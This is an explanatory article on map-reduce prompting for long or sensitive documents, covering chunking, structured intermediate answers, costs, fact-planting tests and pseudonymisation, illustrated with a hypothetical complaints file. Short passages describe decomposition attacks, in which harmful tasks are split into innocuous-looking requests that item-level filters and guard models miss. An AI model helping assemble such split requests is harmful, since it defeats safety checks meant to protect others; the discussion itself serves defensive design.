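# Map-reduce prompting for long or sensitive documents, and how to tell when harmless parts add up to a harmful whole

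## What map-reduce prompting is and why splitting a task raises a safety question

Map-reduce prompting is a way to give a language model work that is too long or too varied for one request. Someone splits the input or task into parts, sends each part to a model in a separate request, called a sub-call, and combines the answers into an aggregate output. When the input is a document, the parts are called chunks, and each is small enough for a single sub-call.

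Documents are usually split because they are long. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its answers tend to get worse well before the window is full. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports this for GPT-5, whose window held 272,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On a task that required combining entries in pairs, the model scored close to zero out of 100 with an input of only 32,000 tokens. Splitting can also save time, since independent sub-calls can run in parallel.

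A hypothetical company with 10,000 staff has a 400-page file of staff complaints. The managers want a summary of what has gone wrong that doesn't reveal who complained. A developer might split the file into forty ten-page chunks. In the map step, forty sub-calls each summarise one chunk, with an instruction to leave out the complainant's name. If the summaries are together too long for one call, a collapse step condenses them in groups. The reduce step then writes the final summary from these summaries. Even if every call follows its instruction, the final summary may still let an attentive colleague identify a complainant.

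### From word counts to summaries of summaries

The name comes from data processing. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) described how Google spread large computations over clusters of ordinary PCs. The programmer writes two functions, an idea taken from the programming language Lisp. The map function turns the input records into labelled intermediate results, and the reduce function merges all results with the same label. To count the words in a collection of documents, map emits each word with a 1 beside it, and reduce adds up the 1s for each word. A master program sends pieces of the input, typically 16 to 64 megabytes each, to worker machines, and reassigns a piece if a worker fails.

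Dean and Ghemawat could guarantee that, if the map and reduce functions were both deterministic, the split computation would give the same output as an ordinary run through the data in sequence. Map-reduce prompting divides and combines work in the same way, but without that guarantee. If a word occurs three times in one file and twice in another, adding the counts gives the correct total of five, but summaries can't be added this way. A summary of forty summaries depends on which details each of the forty calls kept and on what the last call produces from them together.

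OpenAI arrived at much the same structure in a different way. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used models from the GPT-3 family, which had a context window of 2,048 tokens. A fixed algorithm cut a book into chunks, the model summarised each one, and it then summarised batches of those summaries until one remained. The researchers wanted people to be able to supervise the model. Judging a summary of a whole novel requires reading the novel first, which they estimated made each judgement more than fifty times as expensive to collect. OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), presents the project as research on human oversight of tasks that are hard to evaluate, and notes that a reader can trace an event in the summary back to the original text.

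Researchers began splitting tasks partly to make the results easier to check. Splitting helps people find a mistake within one passage, but it helps less with problems that span several. Wu and colleagues reported that their summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context, even though they had tried to reduce the problem by giving each sub-call as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. Designers can therefore choose how isolated each sub-call is.

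Software libraries then made the pattern routine. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM×MapReduce*, credit LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, with introducing the pattern for those models. LangChain's *Migrating from MapReduceDocumentsChain* gives an example in which a blog post is split into 14 chunks and summarised in 17 calls: 14 to summarise the chunks, two to collapse the summaries and one to write the final version. LangChain now labels the original component "legacy" and steers developers to its newer framework, LangGraph, which runs the same 17 calls. LlamaIndex, a rival library, offers a similar mode called "tree_summarize", described in its *Response Synthesizer* documentation, and a sequential alternative called "refine", in which each call receives the next chunk and the answer so far.

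Researchers still test the method on documents too long for one request, with mixed results. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) applied it to 817 questions about documents of 100 pages or more, which a model read as page images. Map-reduce scored 0.193, against 0.204 for sending all the pages at once. The study attributes the lower score to splitting, which loses context that runs across chunks, and to the reduce step, which cannot recover evidence that was not extracted from any chunk. Zhou and colleagues call the underlying difficulty inter-chunk dependency, meaning that the evidence lies in several chunks and each piece needs the others. This dependency reduces accuracy, but it also matters to someone who has to keep a secret, because a revealing fact can be spread across chunks without appearing in any one of them.

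### One instruction for every chunk, or a different instruction for each call

Zhou and colleagues write the map step as s_i = f_map(x_i, Q), where x_i is a chunk, Q is the user's query and s_i is the intermediate answer. Every sub-call gets the same Q, and only the chunk changes. Book summaries work this way, and Wu and colleagues remark that all the tasks in their tree are extremely similar to one another. The complaints file is handled the same way, so anyone who reads a single sub-call learns that the whole job is to summarize complaints without names, but doesn't see the content of the other 39 chunks.

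A splitter can also divide the task itself, giving each sub-call a different instruction. Wu and colleagues give the example of a research report on climate change interventions. One part is to list the most promising interventions, and a smaller part is to say how effective reducing food waste would be. In the notation above, separate queries q_1 to q_n replace Q, and none of them has to mention the report. Someone who saw only the food waste question could not tell whether it was for a policy report, a school essay or a restaurant's business plan.

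This difference matters for safety because each method hides a different part of the task. If a system repeats one instruction over many chunks, each sub-call shows the purpose but contains only some of the data. When the instructions differ, the purpose may not be visible in any single sub-call, even if every sub-call receives the same document. Real systems mix the two methods, for instance by dividing a research task into separate questions and running each question over many files.

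### Who does the splitting, and who can see the whole task

In the simplest arrangement, a developer's code splits the task. LangChain's *Workflows and agents* describes such programs as workflows with predetermined code paths. For example, the developer might decide in advance that one call will look for keywords while another checks the formatting. No model needs to receive the entire file, but the operator's software still holds all of it, along with every instruction and intermediate answer, and the operator can inspect any of this before releasing the result.

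A model can do the splitting too. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that analyses a user's question, plans the research and starts several subagents, usually three to five at a time. (An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop.) The subagents search in parallel, each in its own context window, and the lead agent writes up what they return. The system identified all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing the work among subagents, while a single agent searching step by step failed.

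The lead agent in such a system has the whole question but little of the evidence, and a subagent is in the opposite position. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation. It gets its own standing instructions, its tools, the prompt that the parent wrote for it, and perhaps a file of project notes. The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the conversation so far. Only a subagent's final message goes back to the parent. Messages from a subagent carry an identifier that links them to the parent's call, so an operator who keeps the logs can reconstruct the task even though no single model saw all of it.

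Recursive language models, which Zhang and colleagues propose, take this separation further. The software stores the user's text as a variable in a programming environment. The top-level model at first receives only facts about the text, such as its length and a short opening passage, and writes code that slices the text and calls a model on the slices. This design scored 58 on the pairs task that GPT-5 failed. A version that could run code on the text but not call a model on the slices scored 43.9, so much of the gain came from keeping the text outside the model's window. This design creates a safety risk because the model that plans the split may never read most of the text. A refusal that depends on that model recognising a dangerous document could fail for that reason alone.

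The last possibility is that a user splits the task, sends the parts as separate requests, perhaps in different sessions or to different companies, and joins the answers elsewhere. Many people work this way for ordinary reasons. It is a decomposition attack when someone does it deliberately to get help with a harmful task through requests that each look harmless. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) showed that such a user can combine several models that are each safe when tested alone. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting this kind of misuse, points out that the assembled whole is never present in any single agent's context. Only the user is certain to have it. A model provider has the requests that reached its own servers, and can relate them only if it keeps a record and can tell which ones belong together.

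### Filters, guard models and monitors

Developers and providers already run safety checks on a model's inputs and outputs. Many of these checks are item-level filters, which judge one request or one answer without seeing the others. Such a filter uses little compute and can act immediately, and it may be all the operator needs when a single message is harmful in itself.

The filter is often a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents one that developers can download. It takes the policy and the content to classify, and returns a conclusion and its reasoning. The content may be one message, one answer or a full chat, so a guard model acts as an item-level filter only if the surrounding code passes it individual items. The same model could also receive the aggregate output.

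Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) observe in *UniGuard* that guard models typically classify only a prompt, a response or a single exchange, and that most have no training on records of agents at work. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including conversations and logs of several agents working together. Training a small guard model on these raised its F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms, by an average of 45 points out of 100 across three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. This large gain suggests that format alone accounts for many failures. But each rewritten case still put the harm inside one record, so the result does not show how a guard model would do when the harm is spread across several records that nobody has joined.

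A monitor is a second system that checks an interaction and flags or blocks what looks harmful. OpenAI describes an internal monitor, Safety Reasoner, which evaluates the outputs of the company's image and video generators step by step and can block them in real time. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power, which gives operators a reason to keep each check short and reserve slower checks for material that already looks suspicious.

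### How forty careful summaries can identify one person

Suppose that one complaint in the company's file spans three chunks, and the summary of each chunk includes one detail about the complainant. The person works nights, as do 200 of the 10,000 staff, joined in the past six months, as did 500, and takes the company bus to work, as do 200. None of the summaries contains a name, and each detail alone fits at least 200 people. If the three traits are independent of one another, the expected number of other employees who share all of them is about 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.2, so there is roughly a four-in-five chance that the complainant is the only person who fits.

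Real traits are rarely independent. If the bus exists for the night shift and all 200 night workers take it, the third detail rules no one out, and about ten colleagues still fit the description. A reader also needs some sign that the details concern the same person, such as a broken loading-bay door that comes up in all three summaries. The reduce step tends to supply that link, because a good summary groups related complaints.

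An item-level filter can correctly pass all forty summaries. The three details first appear together in the reduce call, but without the staff list the model can't determine how few people they describe. A colleague on the night shift might know at once. The company is well placed to check, since it runs the code and holds the file, the summaries and the list of employees. A provider that receives the parts of somebody else's task as unrelated requests has far less information. In both situations, the practical question is when the combination is more harmful than any of its parts, and who can notice.

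## Splitting a long document and combining the answers

A developer building a map-reduce pipeline must decide whether to split the document, where to cut it, what to ask about each chunk, what form the intermediate answers should take, when to collapse them and how to test the result. Each decision affects which facts reach the final answer. The complaints file is a convenient example because its 400 pages, at about 500 tokens each, come to 200,000 tokens.

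### When splitting helps

Many current models can read a file of this length in one call. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists context windows from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol. The file would fill the smaller window, leaving no room for instructions or an answer, but take up only a fifth of the larger one. So the developer can often choose whether to split the file, and needs to know which method gives the better answer.

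Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, write the quality of a split pipeline, as a fraction of the ideal score, as a product of three fractions:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

The task fraction is what an ideal combiner could score if every sub-call gave the best possible answer for its chunk. It falls below 1 when the task needs connections that these answers can't convey. The aggregation fraction measures how far the real combiner falls short of the ideal one, and the model fraction measures the damage from mistakes in the sub-calls. If the three are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, they multiply to about 0.77, so the pipeline keeps about 77% of the ideal score. One long call avoids the first two losses, but the model tends to make more mistakes as its input grows. Xu and colleagues prove that if the loss from these mistakes grows faster than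 the length of the input, while each chunk adds no more than a fixed loss, splitting must score higher than one long call beyond some length.

The experiments covered six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens. When the task was to find, for example, the second-smallest number in a long list, Llama 3.1 70B was right 9% of the time in a single call and 57% of the time with chunks of 16,000 tokens. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 33% in a single call. Splitting did not help when the model had to name a masked speaker in a dialogue script. Llama scored 18% with the whole script and between 4% and 17% with chunks, presumably because the clues lie in how the characters talk to one another across many scenes.

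Those models date from 2024, but later ones also lose information in long inputs. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) had 12 models summarise 100 civil rights lawsuits, each with between about 32,000 and 512,000 tokens of documents. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55% of the checklist facts that appeared in expert summaries, and 67% of the checklist facts it gave were correct. Ten of the 12 models left out more than they got wrong. When a model went through the documents chunk by chunk and extracted checklist items, recall (the share of facts found) was 28 points higher on average than in the top models' summaries. This comparison overstates the benefit of splitting, because it sets a list of extracted items against a prose summary, which has to leave things out.

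Another option is to let the model read selectively. Belcak and colleagues stored each long input as files and gave the model command-line tools to search and open parts of them. Across seven benchmarks, this changed accuracy by −0.4 to +40.0 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by +1.0 to +30.9 points for GPT 5.6 Sol, compared with giving the model the full input. Some of the gain may come from the tools, which can count and search exactly. The amount of text the model processed hardly grew with document length, which suggests that most questions depended on a small part of the document.

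"When did the loading-bay door first break?" is a question of that kind, and a model with a search tool should answer it with less compute than a map-reduce pipeline. A summary of everything staff complained about is different because any page might contain a complaint. LangChain's *How to summarize text through parallelization* recommends map-reduce when a reader can understand each part without the earlier ones, and gives a collection of short documents as an example. Most of the complaints file meets that condition.

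### Where to cut

It is usually best to cut a document where the text already has a break. Zhou and colleagues fit as many whole paragraphs as they can into each chunk. They split a paragraph only if it is too long for one chunk, and then at a punctuation mark. In the complaints file, the natural unit is a single complaint.

The best chunk size varies with the task and the model. Zhou and colleagues tried sizes from 500 to 6,000 tokens on a question-answering task and found that larger chunks generally did better, though the gains shrank as chunks grew. *ToM* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a tree-based method described below, did best with chunks of 1,000 tokens on documents that averaged 4,900. It scored 59.3 at that size, compared with 57.4 at 500 tokens and 55.8 at 4,000.

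A developer can find a reasonable chunk size by trying several on a few sample documents. When Xu and colleagues did this for question answering, five documents per size were enough to find a best-scoring size for all three models they tested. Summarisation was harder. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best size on a five-document sample was 16,000 tokens, which scored 0.24 on the full set. They needed ten documents to find the better size of 8,000 tokens, which scored 0.28.

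Many pipelines also overlap the chunks, repeating the end of one at the start of the next so that a short passage at the boundary appears whole in one of them. The evidence that this helps is weak. When Xu and colleagues added a 1,000-token overlap to 16,000-token chunks, Llama's question-answering score fell from 0.63 to 0.54 and its summarisation score rose from 0.24 to 0.25. An overlap can't connect passages fifty pages apart, and it may be unnecessary if the cuts fall between complaints.

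Overlap also creates duplicates. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes a pipeline, built on a Bengali language model, that repeats three sentences between chunks and then removes near-copies from the chunk summaries. It treats two sentences as copies if their Jaccard similarity, the fraction of their combined content that appears in both, is above 0.75. In the complaints file, a complaint inside an overlap could be counted twice. If every intermediate answer includes a case number, ordinary code can remove the repeats exactly.

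### What to ask of each chunk

The obvious map prompt, which asks the original question about a chunk instead of the whole document, gives wrong answers for some tasks. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and the list is split into one chunk containing 3 and 9 and another containing 5 and 8. The right answer is 5, but if each sub-call reports the second-smallest number in its own chunk, the reduce call receives only 9 and 8. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the instructions for this task, the new instructions told each sub-call to report the two smallest numbers in its chunk, which guarantees that the right answer reaches the reduce call.

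The same problem would arise if the company's managers asked which department had the most complaints. A department that comes second in every chunk can come first overall, so each sub-call has to return a count for every department it finds. In general, the sub-calls return enough information if someone could work out the final answer from the intermediate answers alone, assuming they are all correct.

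Xu and colleagues found that instructions written by a model beat simple manual ones on the two tasks they compared. Such instructions still need checking. For a multiple-choice question about how people dress for a graduation, the rewritten prompt told each sub-call to concentrate on one of the four options, without saying which. A sub-call that followed this instruction could discard evidence for the other three.

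### Making the intermediate answers fit together

Two problems remain even if every sub-call follows its instructions. The first is the inter-chunk dependency described earlier, in which the evidence spans several chunks. Suppose chunk 4 contains a complaint that "the door we reported in March" has jammed again, and chunk 19 contains the March report, which is about loading bay 6. Both chunks are needed to establish that the door in bay 6 has failed twice. The second problem is contradiction between chunks, which Zhou and colleagues call inter-chunk conflict. A supervisor might write in chunk 9 that the door now works, while a driver writes in chunk 23 that it doesn't.

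Their method, LLM×MapReduce, tackles both problems by fixing the format of the intermediate answers. It needs no extra training. Each sub-call returns four fields:

- the facts in the chunk that bear on the question
- a rationale, which explains how those facts lead to an answer
- the answer itself, or a "no information" marker if the chunk contains nothing relevant
- a confidence score out of 5

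The software drops chunks marked "no information". Collapse calls return the same four fields, so the reduce call's input has the same format however many rounds of collapsing came before.

The extracted facts let the reduce call join evidence from different chunks. Chunk 4 doesn't identify the door that jammed, but its sub-call can record that staff had reported the door in March. If the sub-call for chunk 19 records that the March report was about bay 6, the reduce call can link the jammed door to bay 6. The same details could help a reader identify the complainant, so a sensitive file needs tighter limits on what each field may contain.

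The model uses the confidence score to resolve contradictions between chunks. Because the sub-calls run separately, one might give 5 points to evidence that another would give 3. Zhou and colleagues therefore put the same scoring example into every prompt, which they call calibration. In the example, a short text says that Jerry is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. The statement that Jerry can swim gets 5 points, that he will become an athlete gets 3.5, and that he can play chess gets 0. One question was where a character in a detective story went to look for a cut-up newspaper. Two chunks pointed to the rubbish, with scores of 3.5 and 4. A third pointed to a newspaper stand, but scored only 1.5 because the inference was weak. The model correctly chose the rubbish.

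These scores help when one answer is well supported and another is a guess, but less so when two clear statements disagree. The supervisor and the driver both say outright whether the door works, so both statements would get 5 points. A developer should add fields for who wrote each statement and when, because the reduce call needs this information to settle the disagreement or report it.

A field for the source page is also useful because it lets a person check a claim against the original. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026), which trains models to extract evidence before they summarise, cautions that a reference to a block of text makes evidence traceable but does not guarantee that the claim is faithful to it. The paper recommends stronger checks on names, numbers, negation and attribution. In the complaints file, a summary that drops a "not" could report a repaired door as broken and still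 cite the correct page.

### How LLM×MapReduce performed

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks from InfiniteBench, a benchmark whose inputs average more than 100,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B, which had a context window of 8,000 tokens, averaged 68.7 out of 100 with the method. GPT-4 averaged 57.3 when it received the input directly. LongAgent, which also splits the input but uses a lead model to merge the answers, averaged 53.8 with the same Llama model.

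Qwen2 72B allows a fairer comparison because the researchers ran it both in a single call and with the method. Its average score rose from 54.7 in a single call to 66.0 with the method. About 70% of that gain came from one task, looking up a value in a long list of random pairs, where the score rose from 29.0 to 98.8. The score for dialogue questions rose from 23.0 to 46.5. Summarisation improved only from 31.9 to 32.4, and finding a number in a list got worse. These results give little reason to expect the method to produce better quality than one long call for a job like the complaints summary.

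The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without calibrated confidence, Llama's average on the English-language tasks fell from 41.2 to 39.2. When they removed the structured format as well, the average fell to 25.9, and the score for finding a number fell from 91.4 to 56.0. The structure therefore contributed much more than the calibration, at least on these tasks.

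### Collapsing, reducing and counting the cost

The number of chunks follows from the length of the document T, the chunk size c and the overlap o:

number of chunks = (T − o) / (c − o), rounded up

For the complaints file, with chunks of 8,000 tokens and an overlap of 800, this is 199,200 / 7,200, or 27.7, so the map step takes 28 calls. (The forty ten-page chunks used earlier would hold about 5,000 tokens each.) If each call returns 500 tokens, the intermediate answers total 14,000. If the developer limits the material for the reduce call to 8,000 tokens, a collapse step must first condense the answers in two groups. A single reduce call then writes the summary from the two results, for a total of 28 + 2 + 1 = 31 calls.

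The table assumes that the instructions take 300 tokens in every call, and that each collapsed answer and the final summary take 1,000.

| Step | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 28 | 230,000 | 14,000 |
| Collapse | 2 | 14,600 | 2,000 |
| Reduce | 1 | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| **Whole pipeline** | **31** | **246,900** | **17,000** |
| One long call | 1 | 200,300 | 1,000 |

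The pipeline reads 23% more tokens than one long call and writes 17 times as many. Nearly half of the extra reading comes from the overlap, and the rest comes from passing intermediate answers to later calls and repeating the instructions in every call. According to Belcak and colleagues, providers quote a fixed price per million tokens regardless of input length. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the pipeline costs 62% more than the single call. Shorter intermediate answers would reduce the extra cost but pass fewer facts to later calls.

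A company that runs the model on its own hardware faces different costs. Belcak and colleagues measured three open-weight models on rented chips at $3.85 per chip-hour. Each generated token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Even a sevenfold saving per token would not make up for writing 17 times as many tokens. Splitting also reduces the computation needed to read the document. In the standard design, a model's attention mechanism compares the input tokens with one another, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. *Structured Prompt Language* (2026) points out that splitting N tokens into k equal chunks cuts this work from about N² to N²/k. With the 28 overlapping chunks here, the map step needs less than a twentieth of the attention work of one long call. The total computation falls by less, because attention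 is only part of it.

Splitting a document is often faster than processing it whole. The 28 map calls can run at the same time, and so can the two collapse calls, so the whole job takes three rounds. On 20 test inputs of 128,000 tokens, Zhou and colleagues found that LLM×MapReduce was faster than processing the full text in the ordinary way. It also ran on two graphics processors, while ordinary processing needed at least four.

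LangChain's example pipeline repeats the collapse step until the answers fit. Its guide suggests capping the number of steps, because the loop could run forever if the condensed answers were no shorter than the originals. It is better to avoid collapsing where possible, since each round can remove a detail. Any of the current models listed above could read all 14,000 tokens in the reduce call, which would cut the total to 29 calls.

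### Grouping related passages first

LLM×MapReduce forms its collapse groups in document order. In the example, chunks 4 and 19 would fall into different groups, so the two halves of the story about the door would be combined only in the reduce call, and only if neither had been dropped during collapse. Guo and colleagues' method, ToM, is designed to bring related passages together earlier.

A small model first turns each chunk into one or more trees, with headings above subheadings and a title, keywords and summary for each part. The software then groups the tops of these trees by similarity of meaning. The main model writes a summary for each group, and the process repeats until a few summaries cover everything. To answer a question, the main model starts at the bottom of the tree. In the map step, it produces an answer for each part, with almost the same four fields as in LLM×MapReduce.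 In the reduce step, it reconciles neighbouring answers and passes the result up to the next level. Because the groups are based on meaning rather than position, the first merge could bring together two passages about the same door, even if they are 150 pages apart.

In the main experiments, however, ToM built its tree from only the seven chunks that a search step ranked most similar to the question. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, that is at most 56,000 tokens, less than a third of a typical input in the hardest tests. This makes sense for a specific question, but a summary of the complaints file would miss everything in the other 21 chunks. Guo and colleagues note that users can switch the selection off, though this takes more computation.

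They tested ToM on 100 open questions and 100 multiple-choice questions from InfiniteBench, about documents that averaged roughly 190,000 tokens. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Method | Open questions (F1) | Multiple choice (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Full document | 13.5 | 45 |
| Search, then one call | 26.0 | 65 |
| LongAgent | 38.0 | 72 |
| ToM | 41.2 | 85 |

The first two comparisons are uneven. GPT-4o's window was shorter than most of these documents, so the "full document" runs used truncated text. The search baseline supplied five 4,000-token chunks, little more than a third of what ToM could use. ToM beat LongAgent, its closest rival, by only 3.2 points on open questions. The paper's text gives 12, but its table contradicts this. ToM needed about 42 calls per question, compared with 63 for LongAgent.

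Guo and colleagues did not compare ToM with LLM×MapReduce, so their results can't show whether a tree works better than a flat list of equally structured answers. The closest evidence is a test in which they removed the upper levels of the tree, which lowered scores by 2 points on open questions and 6 on multiple choice. Removing the confidence scores lowered them by about 7 points on each. They attribute these figures to DeepSeek-V3, but several of the baseline scores match those they report for GPT-4o, so the sizes of these drops are only a rough guide.

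### Keeping a running summary instead

A pipeline can also read the chunks in order and update one summary as it goes, as LlamaIndex's "refine" mode does. Each call then includes some information from the earlier chunks. But each update can overwrite details from them, and the calls have to run one after another.

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on 100 recent books averaging 190,000 tokens, about the length of the complaints file. GPT-4 summarised each book both ways, and four paid annotators marked every passage in the summaries that confused them. They marked 840 passages in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The most common fault in both was a person or thing that appeared without enough explanation.

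The researchers then used GPT-4 to find the same kinds of fault, and scored each summary by its percentage of clear sentences. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, Claude 2 scored 91.1 when it merged separate summaries and 78.6 when it updated a running one. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, the scores were nearly equal, at 90.3 for merging and 90.9 for updating. A book of average length takes more than 90 steps with the small chunks and three with the large ones, so frequent rewriting seems to be the main reason the running summary scored lower with small chunks.

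Readers wanted more than coherence. When the annotators compared GPT-4's summaries in pairs, they preferred the running summary's level of detail 83% of the time and the merged summary's 11%. They preferred the merged summary for structure, 59% to 35%, and overall, 54% to 44%. The study didn't systematically check whether either kind of summary was true to the book.

*BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested what summaries contained by generating questions about 30 classic novels and having a model answer them from 300-token summaries. With GPT-4o-mini, answers from merged summaries scored 22.5 for word overlap with the correct answers, and answers from running summaries scored 21.9. Merged summaries also scored slightly higher in each of three length groups. The differences are small, and the model may have already known some of the novels.

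In tests by Zhou and colleagues, passing a running summary from chunk to chunk worked much worse than map-reduce for finding specific facts. Chain-of-Agents, which uses a running summary, averaged 16.0 on InfiniteBench with Llama 3 70B, against 68.7 for LLM×MapReduce. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later chunks can overwrite key clues in the summary.

Newer models seem to lose less when they work from a condensed record. Belcak and colleagues had agents replace their own history with a short summary whenever it passed a set length. On six sets of long tasks, such as fixing software, the change in accuracy ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT 5.6 Sol. The agents could usually look things up again in these tasks. They also describe a case in which condensing must fail. An agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and keeps only a fixed-length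 summary will eventually be unable to say how a particular toss landed. Their remedy is to keep the full record outside the model's context and let the model search it.

The choice depends mostly on how the parts of the document relate to one another:

- One long call is the simplest option when the file fits comfortably and the task depends on connections throughout the text, provided that tests show the model still works well at that length.
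- A running summary suits a story or the history of a single case, where later parts make little sense without earlier ones. It works best with a few large chunks.
- Map-reduce suits many fairly independent items and jobs that have to finish quickly. Each intermediate answer comes from one known chunk, which makes mistakes easier to trace and can keep a malicious instruction in one document away from the sub-calls that read the others.

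Map-reduce is a reasonable default for the complaints file. It is most likely to fail on complaints that refer back to earlier ones, so the developer should test those in particular.

### Planting facts to see what survives

A developer can find out what a pipeline loses by adding known facts to a copy of the document and looking for them in the output. In the usual version, the needle-in-a-haystack test, the developer hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model for it. Zhou and colleagues used this test to show that LLM×MapReduce could find a fact in up to 1.28 million tokens. *SCOUT* (2026) argues that near-perfect scores on such tests create an illusion that models have mastered long texts, and cites results in which models fail to combine evidence from different places. A map-reduce pipeline also has an advantage on this test, because the sentence lies within one chunk and the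 sub-call for that chunk receives the question.

Belcak and colleagues used two harder tests, BABILong and Counting-Stars. BABILong scatters short facts through the text of books, and answering its questions requires several of these facts. Counting-Stars scatters 32 marked numbers through a text. In one variant, some of the numbers are wrong at first and corrected later, which also tests how a method handles contradictions.

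A developer can build a small version for the complaints file by planting three types of material. The first type is a fact contained in a single chunk, such as a complaint that the canteen freezer failed on 3 June. The second is a fact split across two chunks. For instance, chunk 4 could mention that forklift 7 moved to warehouse C in March, and chunk 22 could contain a complaint that the forklift that came to warehouse C in March has faulty brakes. A reader needs both chunks to know that forklift 7 is dangerous. These chunks fall into different collapse groups, so both details have to reach the reduce call. The third type is a statement that a later complaint corrects.

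The planted complaints should read like the real ones, since an odd sentence is easier to notice and inflates the result. They should also be serious enough that a good summary would include them, since leaving out a minor complaint may be the right decision.

To score the output, the developer can borrow the method of Miyazato and colleagues and have a model answer questions from the summary alone. The model should also answer the same questions from a summary of the original file, without the planted facts, to show how often it guesses correctly. A 1,000-token summary has room for only a few extra facts, so it is better to plant five in each of twelve runs than sixty in one. Testing more facts in total gives a more precise estimate of the loss rate. If all 20 planted facts survive, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If all 60 survive, the limit falls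 to about 5%.

Counting the facts that remain after each step shows where they are lost. Suppose that 57 of 60 single facts appear in the map answers, 45 in the collapsed answers and 44 in the final summary. The collapse step has lost 12 of the 16 missing facts, so the developer should allow longer collapsed answers or raise the reduce limit. The map step needs particular attention for two-part facts, because half of a fact can look trivial on its own. For example, a sub-call that has to be brief may leave out that a forklift has moved. If both halves reach the reduce call and the summary still doesn't connect them, the problem is in the reduce prompt or the model.

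## Handling sensitive documents: what each sub-call may see and return

A pipeline that keeps every important fact in the complaints file could still be unsafe to use. Some of the facts are private. Some of the text may come from an employee who wants to manipulate the model, and some complaints may describe violence or harassment that a model declines to summarise. The developer can address all three problems by controlling what each sub-call receives and returns, but a measure that helps with one can make another worse.

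### Replacing names before the split

The surest way to keep a name out of a summary is to remove it before a model reads the text. Redaction software deletes names, addresses and identifying numbers, while pseudonymisation software replaces each with a stand-in such as PERSON_7.

Both work better on the whole file than on separate chunks. If chunk 4 names Sarah Archer and chunk 19 mentions only "Archer", software that sees chunk 19 alone may not recognise the word as a name. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) found that even within a single document, the best existing tool for UK English sometimes masked a person's full name but missed the same name in the signature. The tool left at least one whole sensitive value visible in 58% of 1,000 synthetic letters, contracts and medical summaries, each containing about 26 such values.

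When Beskorovainyi's own program finds a name, it masks that name wherever it recurs. Together with extra rules for numbers and addresses, this cut the share of documents with leaks to 0.2%. The rate would probably be higher on real documents, because Beskorovainyi developed and tested the program only on documents from the same generator.

Even software that catches 99.9% of the mentions of people will miss about three if the complaints contain 3,000. The company has a list of its staff, so ordinary code can search the redacted file for every name on the list. That search won't find nicknames or misspellings, so a person would have to look for those in a sample of pages.

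Pseudonyms need a single table for the whole file. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) describes a procedure for interview excerpts. The software finds the names in all the excerpts, groups spellings that seem to refer to the same person, gives each group one pseudonym, and stores the table separately under restricted access. If each chunk had its own table, PERSON_1 could be a driver in chunk 4 and a supervisor in chunk 19, and the reduce call might attribute the supervisor's conduct to the driver. However, grouping by spelling can merge two people called Smith. Beskorovainyi's program gives an ambiguous mention a separate pseudonym, which avoids false accusations but can make one supervisor with six complaints look like two with three each.

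Consistent stand-ins also weaken privacy. If PERSON_7 appears in three intermediate answers, a reader knows that all three describe the same person. The managers need that link for a supervisor named in repeated complaints, but rarely for the people who complain. One compromise is to use consistent stand-ins for the accused and the plain word "complainant" for everyone who complained. Code should count the distinct complainants before making this replacement, because afterwards nobody can tell whether five complaints came from five people or one.

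Some outputs, such as letters, need the real names restored. In Beskorovainyi's UK tests, the program left only one stand-in unrestored across 760 model answers, but one of the two models made up 21 stand-ins that matched nobody. Code can catch made-up stand-ins by checking the output against the table that links stand-ins to names.

### Where the model runs, and what remains afterwards

Pseudonyms limit what an outside provider receives, but a company that runs the model on its own hardware sends the provider nothing. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court has been moving to an internal model since 2021.

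But local hardware often restricts the choice of model. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) kept interviews with survivors of firearm violence on university servers. They used models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and because they were short of computing capacity, they cut the interviews into pieces of at most 256 tokens, about a paragraph each. The models refused many of these pieces, as described below.

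A local model can handle the map step and pass only its intermediate answers to a stronger remote model. The remote model's provider then sees much less text, but it still sees the details that the local model selected as important, and those may be the ones that identify someone.

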